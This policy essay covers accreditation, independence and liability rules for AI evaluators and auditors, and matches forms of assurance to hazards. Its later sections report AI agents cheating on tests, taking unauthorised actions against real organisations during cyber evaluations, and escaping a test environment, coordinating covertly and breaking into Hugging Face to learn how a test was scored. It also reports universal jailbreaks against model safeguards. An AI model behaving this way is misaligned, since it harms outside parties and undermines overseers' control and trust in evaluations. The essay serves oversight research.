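The closest thing to a proficiency test so far is a November 2024 exercise, described in Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B. On grade school maths problems, the model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. The institutes shared their code and found differences in how they extracted the model's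 answers and how long they let it write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

The gap was wider on a reading test that included unanswerable questions. The UK reported 73.3 ± 0.4, Singapore 77.5, and the US 82.7 ± 0.3. The British and American scores differ by 9.4 points, almost 19 times their combined margin of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 points. The stated margins therefore left out the main source of variation, which was how the institutes instructed the model. The US had spent extra time improving its instructions and let the model reason step by step.

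The maths result is a good argument for proficiency tests, because the comparison exposed a mistake that an institute working alone might have missed. The reading result is harder to interpret, because the institutes deliberately used different instructions and so in effect measured different things.

The usual way of scoring proficiency tests can fail the evaluator who best draws out a model's ability. Organisers often calculate *z* = (*x* − *X*)/*σ*, where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and *σ* is the spread the organiser will tolerate. A laboratory more than three units from zero normally fails. Suppose most evaluators find that a model completes an attack in 10% of attempts, and the organiser accepts that value and tolerates a spread of five percentage points. An evaluator who gets 40% has a *z* of 6 and fails, but she may be the only one who drew out the model's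 full ability. An organiser should check whether an unusually high score is genuine before treating it as an error.

The *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, was larger but did not compare laboratories in this way. In its cyber part, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models with the same basic settings, then each varied different conditions. One model passed on some attempts and failed on others for 39 of 79 tasks, and the other model did so for 45. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The models also ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, according to a summary in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. An accredited laboratory would have to treat such faults as defective equipment.

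### What an uncertainty statement should include

Many evaluators use a second model to grade the results, which adds another source of error. In the joint exercise's section on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two judge models disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied four scoring methods to the same 2,160 runs. A judge model gave the same verdict as the benchmark's own scoring rules in only 56.2% of runs, but repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded a run twice. Repeating the grading would therefore make the result look far more reliable than it is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) likewise suggests that the choice of judge may distort results more than random error does.

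Rules about how to score cheating can matter even more. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. It tried to estimate how long a task could take a human before the model's success rate fell to 50%. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, R&D World reports. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said that none of these numbers was robust, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR was right to say so, and a good accreditation scheme would protect evaluators who do the same.

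NIST has begun to address the statistics of AI evaluation. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues warn in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that some common calculations produce invalid uncertainty estimates. When the British and American institutes jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3, they gave it a wider uncertainty interval than other models because, according to NIST, its score came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

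ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that declares a pass or fail to state its "decision rule", meaning how it took uncertainty into account. Readers need to know the rule because two evaluators can reach different verdicts from the same result. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts and the danger threshold is 50%, one evaluator could pass it because the measured rate is 30%, while another could refuse because the true rate may be above 50%.

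The standard would also help with the imagined release. A laboratory must identify the item it tested and state that its results apply only to that item. If someone else chose the sample, the laboratory must also state in its report that the results apply to the sample as received. The evaluator would therefore have had to warn readers that the company had picked the copy.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

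Certification is further along. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's arrangements for governing its AI work. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard as covering leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and continual improvement. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification under the standard.

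Such a certificate means that a certification body found that the company's management system met the standard, within a stated scope. It does not mean that anyone tested a model for dangerous abilities. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42001 is not a technical specification for individual AI systems, and that certification does not automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act.

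An auditor certifying the imagined company might well find the untested version, because she would look at how the company controls changes. She would record a failure and require the company to correct its procedure, but she would not have to test the model. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certification body returns only about once a year, with a full reassessment every three years. A frontier developer may release several models between visits.

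A system for accrediting the bodies that issue these certificates is already in operation. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets additional requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. The accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand has accredited Intertek to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. In September 2025, UKAS was close to accrediting seven certification bodies, including Schellman, and was processing twelve more applications. This system is the best argument for the certification template, but it is also a reason for caution, because a government that wanted quick results could require the available certificate and leave the model untested.

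ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certification, would apply more directly to the model itself, because a certifier could declare that a particular version met a published safety requirement. However, any testing behind a product certificate has to meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025, so the problems with accrediting assessors as laboratories would have to be solved first. Product certification also needs an agreed requirement, such as a maximum success rate on a cyber test, and a rule for when an update invalidates the certificate. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that findings should never be applied to a whole model family or brand, and that an updated version needs a new review.

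### The case for inspection

Inspection may suit much current evaluation work better than laboratory testing or certification. An inspector examining an unusual crane may have no exact specification to compare it with, so ISO/IEC 17020 lets inspectors use professional judgement to assess items against general requirements. METR made a similar judgement when it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was "unlikely" to be able to fully automate AI research.

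An inspection scheme could assess whether METR's staff were competent, whether they recorded their reasons, and whether commercial pressure had affected them. It would not require them to replace a judgement such as "unlikely" with a measurement. However, two competent inspectors could disagree, and it would be hard to show which was wrong. Despite this, inspection seems a sensible template for overall judgements about a model, but evaluators should still have to meet laboratory standards for any success rates they report.

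### What governments are planning

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying assurance processes, and accrediting firms. The government chose to start with individuals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. A consortium chaired by BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, has since begun work. Its first-year tasks are a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information assessors need, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Professional certification would come later, probably starting with AI auditors, so dangerous-capability testers may have to wait longer.

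The EU AI Office is still working out how independent the outside evaluators in the Code of Practice should be and what qualifications they should have. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought expert views on both questions for a July workshop, but did not mention accreditation, which Soder and Oueslati had in 2025 urged the Office to introduce. The workshop also excluded the independent experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations.

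In the US, NIST already accredits about 630 laboratories in other fields, according to PolicyRisk's *Lab Cred Check*. For AI evaluation, it has so far offered voluntary guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on a draft guide until March 2026, acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". In November, Kalkar and colleagues wrote that there were no criteria or institutions for accrediting AI evaluators.

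American legislators are moving faster than the standards. California passed a law in September 2026 under which a state agency will designate verification organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, though developers do not have to use them. A draft federal bill from June would have had NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license most assessors of catastrophic risk. But CAISI also tests frontier models under voluntary agreements (NIST, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues think the body that designates assessors should not conduct evaluations, and ISO/IEC 17011 bars accreditation bodies from offering the services they accredit. CAISI would therefore have needed to separate its licensing from its testing.

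### Whether accreditation would freeze immature methods

The UK government worries that certifying assurance processes now could imply a consensus that does not exist and make it harder for firms to update their methods. This risk is serious in AI. For example, a scheme that had required the old version of ExploitBench might have kept evaluators running an outdated test.

The danger comes mainly from a fixed list of approved tests, which ISO/IEC 17025 does not require. A laboratory may develop its own method if it validates it, and accreditation bodies in other fields sometimes grant a "flexible scope" that lets a laboratory update its methods without waiting for approval. Validation is still essential, because an evaluator can correctly follow a bad method. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore introduce requirements in stages. Assessors would first have to show expertise and good quality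 management. Once validated methods existed, assessors would have to use them. Until then, they would have to disclose when no reliable method could answer a question. Each designation would also be limited to defined kinds of work, so an expert on classroom tutors could not automatically test cyber abilities.

Proficiency tests could start before accreditation does. An organiser could give several evaluators the same frozen model and let each choose a method. This would encourage better elicitation instead of tying them to an old procedure. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding some proficiency tests among evaluators' routine work, as forensic laboratories can do, to see how well they perform when they don't know they are being tested. The international network of institutes completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July, covering elicitation, scoring and record-keeping, according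 to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If evaluators followed it and their results on the same model still differed widely, an accreditation body would know that the guidance was not yet precise enough to enforce.

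## What independence and liability rules should bind auditors and evaluators?

Accreditation can show that an assessor is competent, but a competent assessor may still go easy on a client. Independence rules are meant to prevent this by limiting the assessor's ties to the company. Liability rules let people sue an assessor whose careless report harmed them. The Illinois Act and the EU's Code of Practice both contain independence rules, but they leave the assessor's liability to older law.

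### Three independence rules

The DSA's rule is in Article 37, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces. The Illinois rule is in Section 10(d) of the Act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly. The Code of Practice defines "independent external" evaluators.

| | DSA, Article 37 | Illinois Act, Section 10(d) | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
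| Who must meet it | Auditors of very large platforms and search engines | Auditors of large frontier developers | Outside evaluators of models |
| Financial ties | No conflict of interest with the company or connected firms | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No financial dependence on the company, its subsidiaries or associates |
| Other work for the company | No related non-audit services for 12 months before and after the audit | No specific limit | No specific limit, unless the work makes the evaluator dependent |
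| Rotation | No more than 10 consecutive years of audits | None | None |
| Fees | Cannot depend on the result | Cannot depend on the result | Not mentioned |
| Control over conclusions | The company must not unduly influence the audit | No specific rule | The evaluator must be free from the company's control, with contract terms to protect this |

The Illinois rule is the easiest to satisfy. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", but the term probably means shares or loans, since the Act expressly allows the developer to pay the auditor. A firm could therefore help a developer write its safety framework and then audit the developer against it. The audit report must disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit, but the firm might not have to mention its earlier advisory contract.

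The Code's rule could cover a conflict of interest that the Illinois rule misses. An evaluator that gets 70% of its income from one developer has a strong reason to please it, even if neither owns a stake in the other. The Code would probably treat this evaluator as financially dependent, though it doesn't specify a percentage. The Code also forbids "operational" dependence, which is harder to interpret because every evaluator depends on the developer for access to an unreleased model. The drafters can't have meant to exclude every evaluator, since the Code requires the developer to provide that access.

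### Whether a developer's evaluator can audit it

The DSA's limit on other services is broad. Under Recital 8 of the European Commission's delegated regulation, it covers both consulting on a platform's internal controls and assessing the platform's compliance for internal purposes, even if the work consists only of individual tests, such as a third party's tests of content moderation. A firm that has only audited the platform's financial accounts can still do the DSA audit.

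Suppose an AI law copied this rule, and an evaluator tested the imagined company's model in March to help its safety team. The evaluator could not start auditing the company until the following March, and it would have to promise not to run such tests again for a year after the audit. If the audit took four months, the evaluator would have to go 28 months without testing for the company. With a new audit every year, no organisation could be both the company's regular evaluator and its auditor.

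Some evaluations would not count, because the recital refers to tests for internal purposes. An evaluator that publishes a test's results could argue that the test is for the public. But many tests both inform the safety team and appear in the system card, so a law that copied the rule would need to say how to treat such tests.

This already matters for ChatGPT, which needs a DSA audit. If OpenAI had privately hired a firm to test whether ChatGPT protects children as the DSA requires, that firm would probably be barred from auditing that duty. A firm that had tested only the underlying model's cyber abilities would have a better case for being allowed to audit, since those tests may be unrelated to DSA compliance. Organisations on an audit team can combine their expertise, but each must be independent, so an accounting firm couldn't hire the barred evaluator as a subcontractor for the audit.

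There are good reasons to bar a company's evaluator from becoming its auditor. The evaluator would be reviewing its own work, and if it had used weak elicitation, it would be unlikely to criticise the company later for relying on the results. It might also want to protect its testing contract. The Counter Extremism Project's *Proposed Digital Services Act* (2021) recommended separating auditing from consulting because firms might give favourable audits to keep their consulting work. It also recommended rotating auditors, since a long relationship can make it harder to report bad news.

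The main argument against barring a developer's evaluators from auditing it is the shortage of experts. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the field has about a year and a half to build the expertise that Illinois will require in 2028. If six organisations could competently assess biological risks and a developer had hired four as evaluators, only two could audit its handling of those risks. Evaluators who had to choose might prefer testing and leave the audits to firms with less technical knowledge. A developer could also disqualify an auditor it feared by hiring that auditor for one small test.

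Product testing offers a more relaxed precedent. The trade magazine SDM reports that US federal law requires recognised testing laboratories to be "completely independent" of the manufacturers whose equipment they test. These laboratories still work for manufacturers, so independence doesn't rule out a commercial relationship. But they don't usually have to judge whether the manufacturer was right to rely on its earlier tests.

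While experts are scarce, it seems better to bar evaluators only from auditing the subjects they tested. An evaluator that tested a model for biological risks should not audit how the developer handled those risks, but it could help audit the developer's security. The lead auditor could still use the biological results as evidence after considering how objective the evaluator was. This rule would prevent evaluators from reviewing their own work, but they would still have an interest in keeping the client, so they should also have to disclose how much the developer pays them for other work.

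### When readers lose money

Courts have long been reluctant to let everyone who reads an audit report sue over its mistakes. In the classic American case, accountants certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern's rubber-importing company in 1924 and supplied 32 numbered copies. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent. An employee had added $706,843 of fictitious sales to the ledger, supported by 17 suspicious invoices. The accountants said they had sampled about 200 invoices but didn't claim to have looked at any of those 17.

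Ultramares, a lender, had insisted on seeing a certified balance sheet from Stern's company and lost money when the company went bankrupt. A jury awarded Ultramares about $187,600 for the accountants' negligence. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) overturned the award for New York's highest court. He agreed that a jury could find the audit careless, but ruled that the accountants owed the duty of care to their client, not to an unknown lender. Otherwise, an honest mistake could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

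The accountants could still be liable to Ultramares for fraud, and the court ordered a new trial on that claim. They had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the company's books, and a jury might find that they had never checked. If so, their honest belief that it matched would be no defence. An evaluator could make the same mistake by writing "we tested the released model" without being able to confirm it. It would be much safer to write "we tested the copy the company gave us".

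Cardozo contrasted the case with an earlier one, in which public weighers had certified the wrong weight for a shipment of beans and given the buyer a copy of the certificate. They were liable because the certificate's purpose was to inform the buyer. An evaluation prepared for a particular hospital that is considering the model is more like that certificate, while one in a public system card is more like the 32 copies of the balance sheet.

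The House of Lords reached a similar result in the UK in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in the company Fidelity and then took it over, relying on its audited accounts. According to E-Law Resources' *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman*, the accounts showed a pre-tax profit of £1.3 million when Fidelity had lost more than £400,000. The judges decided only whether the auditors would owe Caparo a duty of care if its allegations were true, not whether the auditors had been careless.

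In Caparo Industries v Dickman, the House of Lords ruled that a company's auditors would not be liable to an investor who relied on their audit to buy shares, even if the audit was careless. For financial losses, someone who makes a careless statement is liable only to a known recipient who relies on it for a specific purpose that the speaker knew about. The law required the audit so that shareholders could exercise their rights at the company's general meeting, not so that they could decide whether to buy more shares. Caparo therefore lost even though it already owned shares when it bought more.

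An Illinois auditor could use the same reasoning to argue that her report is meant to help the state and the public check compliance, not to help a bank choose a model. *Caparo* doesn't bind American courts, but some have reached similar conclusions. Berkman Klein Center's *Economic Harm* quotes a Massachusetts court that refused to protect every foreseeable reader of an audit report, partly because the client controls who receives it.

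These rules could bias an evaluator towards good news. A developer has a contract with the evaluator, so it might sue if a careless false alarm delayed a profitable launch. A customer who lost money because of a careless all-clear would usually have a much weaker claim.

### When people are injured

American courts have been more willing to let injured people sue product testers. Under a widely used rule, someone who takes on work they should recognise as necessary for other people's safety must do it with reasonable care. They can be liable for physical harm if their carelessness increased the danger, if they took over a duty their client owed to others, or if someone relied on their work.

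In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (Steel, 1967), an exploding fire extinguisher had injured a man. Its label said that it had been tested to 500 pounds of pressure and bore the name of Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), a testing company. UL argued that it had neither made nor sold the extinguisher and had no contract with the man. The judge refused to dismiss the claim on those grounds before trial, but he assumed, without deciding, that UL had been careless.

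A tester is not responsible for every hazard in a product. In *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (Fybel, 2003), a California appeals court rejected a claim against Underwriters Laboratories (UL) by the family of Raymond Dekens, who had repaired small appliances for more than 35 years and died with a cancer caused by asbestos. UL had tested appliances for hazards such as fire, electric shock and sharp edges, but had never undertaken to test whether their asbestos could cause cancer. The family pointed out that UL's website described its work as testing for "public safety", but the court did not think this made UL responsible for asbestos.

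An evaluator that clearly limited its report to cyberattacks would have a good defence if the model later helped someone make a pathogen. Claiming that the model was "safe" would be riskier, because a court might decide that the evaluator had accepted responsibility for risks it hadn't tested.

Testers may also have to correct an old approval. Fybel describes a plumbing association that kept a plastic pipe in its directory for 14 months after learning that the pipe might not meet its standard. During that time, builders installed the pipe in an apartment complex, where it deteriorated. An appeals court allowed a claim against the association to proceed. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who learned that the imagined company had supplied an outdated model should correct the report, especially if customers still relied on it.

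A victim of an AI disaster would still struggle to prove that the evaluator's mistake contributed to it. A criminal might have caused the immediate harm, and the developer might have released the model whatever the evaluator reported.

*Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, involved something closer to a compliance audit. In 2008 Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants made by a French company. Two years later, the French authorities found that the company had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards, and she had the implants removed. The manufacturer became insolvent, so she sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, which had audited its quality system for EU certification. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the problem if it had inspected the delivery notes and invoices.

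The court ruled that TÜV had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine implants or read business records. But if evidence suggested that the implants might not meet the rules, TÜV had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also said that certification was meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages. National courts had already disagreed about TÜV's liability. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a French court found TÜV liable in 2013, whether or not the manufacturer had deceived it, while German courts had rejected such claims.

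An auditor of a frontier developer could likewise have no general duty to test the model but still have to investigate warning signs. If the auditor of the imagined release had noticed that the model identifiers didn't match and done nothing, she would have a much weaker defense against liability than if the company had given her convincing forgeries.

### What reasonable care means for an evaluator

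A court can compare an auditor's work with a professional standard such as ISAE 3000. It might ask whether she tested the controls she relied on and resolved conflicts in the evidence. Financial auditors also have regulators that set and enforce standards. AI evaluators have no equivalent profession, so a court would probably need expert testimony on what a reasonable evaluator would have done.

The Code of Practice could help in judging whether an evaluator was careful. It suggests ways to make tests more accurate, including using large enough samples, reading the model's transcripts, repeating tests under different conditions, and keeping human graders' expectations from influencing their grades. These suggestions apply to developers that signed the Code and don't set a legal standard for evaluators. But an evaluator who ignored most of them without a good reason would find it hard to show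 that they had been careful.

The court would also have to consider the evaluator's contract. Ten days of access may be too little to rule out a dangerous ability, but the evaluator could still act reasonably by doing what was possible in that time and saying clearly what remained untested. A confident all-clear based on the same work would be much harder to defend, as would ignoring a sudden, unexplained drop in a model's score.

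Developers' control over publication makes it harder for evaluators to be independent. Anthropic, for example, could edit METR's text on Claude Mythos 5.2, and it redacted key evidence from METR's October assessment. Security justifies some redactions, but evaluators should be free to refuse to put their name to a report if an edit makes it misleading, and to say publicly that they refused.

The DSA rules offer a useful model. The European Commission says that a platform should not use its contract to influence the auditor's methods, tests or conclusions, and that the contract should be attached to the audit report. Doing the same with evaluation contracts would let readers see whether the developer controlled the scope or could veto publication. The Code also bars developers from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder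 for a developer to learn the test and train the next model to pass it.

### How much liability to impose

The Illinois General Assembly's Act fines only developers, so an auditor who writes a careless report faces no fine under it. The Act gives injured people no new right to sue but preserves their rights under other laws, so an injured person would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

Quoting an auditor could also protect a developer. Wilson Elser's *NJ District Court Issues Warning to Product Manufacturers Advertising Regulatory Approval* describes a ruling that a company does not make a false statement by truthfully saying that its product is certified, even if the certifier made a mistake. The court found decisions to the same effect in six states, including Illinois. If courts extended this rule to AI audits, a developer could advertise a mistaken clean report without making a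 false statement, while many customers who relied on the report could not sue the auditor. They might still have a claim over the model itself.

Greater liability would give assessors a stronger reason to be careful, but unlimited liability could drive them away. Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 for a test and has a one in 1,000 chance of being held liable for a $1 billion disaster. Its expected liability is $1 million, or twice its fee. If the law capped liability at $10 million, its expected liability would be $10,000. A small research organisation might have less than $10 million, so a higher cap would do little to make it more careful or compensate victims.

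Liability can also make reports less useful. *Dekens* gives testers a reason to list exactly what they tested, which helps readers, but also a reason to avoid testing for the most dangerous hazards. DSA auditors already withhold conclusions on duties under investigation, possibly in part because they fear lawsuits. A government that increases liability should therefore also set a minimum scope for assessments, so that an assessor can't reduce its risk by leaving out biological weapons.

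A safe harbour, which protects people from legal claims if they meet certain conditions, could make this work more attractive. The Code's ban on retaliating against evaluators of released models is one kind of safe harbour, but it doesn't protect an evaluator from a claim by someone injured after relying on the findings.

A broader safe harbour could protect evaluators from claims over honest mistakes if they used a suitable method, disclosed its limits, followed up warning signs and corrected the report when they learned of an error. It should not cover fraud or recklessness. It also should not limit suitable methods to a fixed list of approved tests, which could go out of date. Auditors need this protection less because they already have professional standards that set out what careful work involves.

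Insurance could pay some victims and give evaluators another reason to be careful, because an insurer might refuse to cover an evaluator who kept poor records. Insurers have supported product testing before. Steel noted that the National Board of Fire Underwriters, whose industry had an interest in preventing fires, sponsored UL. But AI insurers have no good record of how often evaluators miss dangerous abilities, and a single disaster could cost more than they had collected in premiums, so they would probably limit their coverage or exclude catastrophes. A government could require evaluators to carry enough insurance to cover a capped liability, but it would need another way to compensate the victims of a billion-dollar disaster.

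## Which form finds which hazards?

Independence and liability rules can make an assessor more careful, but a careful assessor may still use a method that cannot find the problem. This table matches each of seven hazards with the form of assurance more likely to find it.

| Hazard | Form more likely to find it | Evidence | When | Published AI cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability above a threshold | Evaluation | Repeated successes on realistic tasks, with refusals off | During training or before release | Several |
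| Safeguards that fail under attack | Evaluation | A working attack on the version the company will sell | Before release and after each change | Several |
| Harmful behaviour in agentic work | Evaluation, if someone also reads the transcripts | Records of what the agent did, not only its score | During long tests and in real use | Several, some found by accident |
| Risky internal use before release | Audit, with an evaluator's help | Security alerts, incident records, a list of models in use | While the use continues, if the auditor is there | One well-documented case |
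| Weak protection of model weights | Audit, with an attempted break-in | Access lists, logs, the result of the break-in | At any time | Indirect evidence only |
| A skipped safety step | Audit | Dated tests and approvals, compared with the framework | Usually months after release | Two allegations |
| A misleading public statement | Audit, sometimes with an evaluator's help | The statement, compared with internal records | After publication | One undecided lawsuit |

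Nobody has run both forms on the same developer over the same period and compared the results, so the evidence for this table is anecdotal. The cases are also a skewed sample, because companies have more reason to publicise an outside finding once they have fixed the problem. OpenAI appears most often partly because it published a detailed account of its worst incident. There is even less evidence about audits, which Illinois will not require until 2028, so the cases that favour them are alleged breaches that an auditor could have checked.

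### Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of a test result changing a release plan. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed the model's development in August 2026, after its evaluations could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber ability, until suitable safeguards were in place. OpenAI released the model in September. Because OpenAI ran the evaluations itself, the case is good evidence for the value of testing but only weak evidence that the tester had to be external.

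Outside testers have a stronger record with safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. Before the launch, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI wrote fixes before launch. The US government's testers at CAISI also broke in by combining ordinary software flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. An auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI reviewed the product's security, but probably would not have found this attack by reading the review.

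A fix also needs checking. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". The Decoder reports that AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's description may still have been accurate, since it only compared the safeguards with the company's earlier ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* explains that OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. An auditor could have checked whether the released system was running the update, but finding out whether the update worked would have required another attack.

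AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, according to the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing to make sure they no longer worked, which is useful but only catches attacks somebody has already found. The number of jailbreaks a company has fixed is therefore a poor measure of its safeguards, and the number of hours a skilled team needs to find a new one would be more informative.

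These outside findings led to fixes, but none stopped a release. No one can yet show that an outside compliance audit of a frontier developer has led to fixes.

### Agents that leave their task

An agent's score may not show what it did during a test. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine cyber test. AISI had run the test 122 times with several models. It counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs.

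Nine of those runs appear to be the nine out of 43 that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5. If so, the other models did this in only one of 79 runs, and an evaluator who ran those models ten times would have had roughly a 12% chance of seeing it.

The evaluation company Irregular had a similar accident. It gave a simulated target an invented name that turned out to be a real web address, and a configuration error left the test connected to the internet. OpenAI says its model exploited the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation. In both tests, the score alone would not have exposed the harm, so evaluators also need to read transcripts and watch network traffic.

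The most serious case happened inside OpenAI. In July 2026, its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). An outside evaluator who tested only models awaiting release would never have seen that model.

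OpenAI had several warnings. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
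| 5 July | The security team opened an incident after an outage, and cyber tests later resumed |
| 11 July | Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

The leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. An auditor working at OpenAI in June could have compared the May observations with the June alert and asked why nobody had connected them. She could have used OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* as criteria, since it has sections on detecting, triaging and investigating safety incidents. But OpenAI's on-call staff had looked at the June alert and let the test continue, so an auditor without a technical expert might have accepted their judgement. An auditor who arrived at the end of the year would have found the same records,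 but only after the break-in.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days investigating at OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first written that the models broke in to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they did so mostly to learn how the test was scored.

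The investigation was neither a compliance audit nor a capability evaluation, and its scope was narrow. OpenAI chose the dates it covered. The investigators did not examine the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's response. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but independence rules are supposed to reduce this kind of pressure.

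### What a records check could settle

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules, which California's SB 53 makes legally binding. It based both accusations on public documents, so an auditor with access to internal ones could probably have found out more.

The first concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a misaligned model, such as one that acts deceptively or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that they were needed only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s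 claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

An auditor could settle part of this dispute. Dated records should show which safeguards were running at launch, and whether OpenAI's safety advisers had adopted the narrower reading before the release or only after the complaint. But a lawyer or a court would have to decide which reading is correct. An evaluator would have to assess whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, which is difficult because OpenAI says it has no definitive test and relies on proxies.

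The second accusation concerns missing risk tiers. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which commits it to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and added that a separate document, its Preparedness Framework, was still the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control.

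OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. An auditor could check in an afternoon, without running any tests, whether it assigned them before each release. If it did not, the auditor would have found a skipped step; otherwise, the only remaining question would be whether OpenAI had promised to publish the tiers.

Misleading statements take longer to check. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments took place under strict control and constant oversight, while it failed to follow its own policies and missed or ignored signs of escape. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control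 of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

An audit is well suited to some of the factual questions. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its published account, OpenAI says its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July and that it notified Hugging Face after linking the two events. The alert logs and the first messages between the companies should show which version is right. An auditor could also compare the 80 incidents with OpenAI's statement in July that it had found "a small number of cases" of models using exposed credentials. The two could be consistent, because an agent can escape control without using anyone's credentials, but the auditor would need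 the full list of incidents to know. California says OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all of them.

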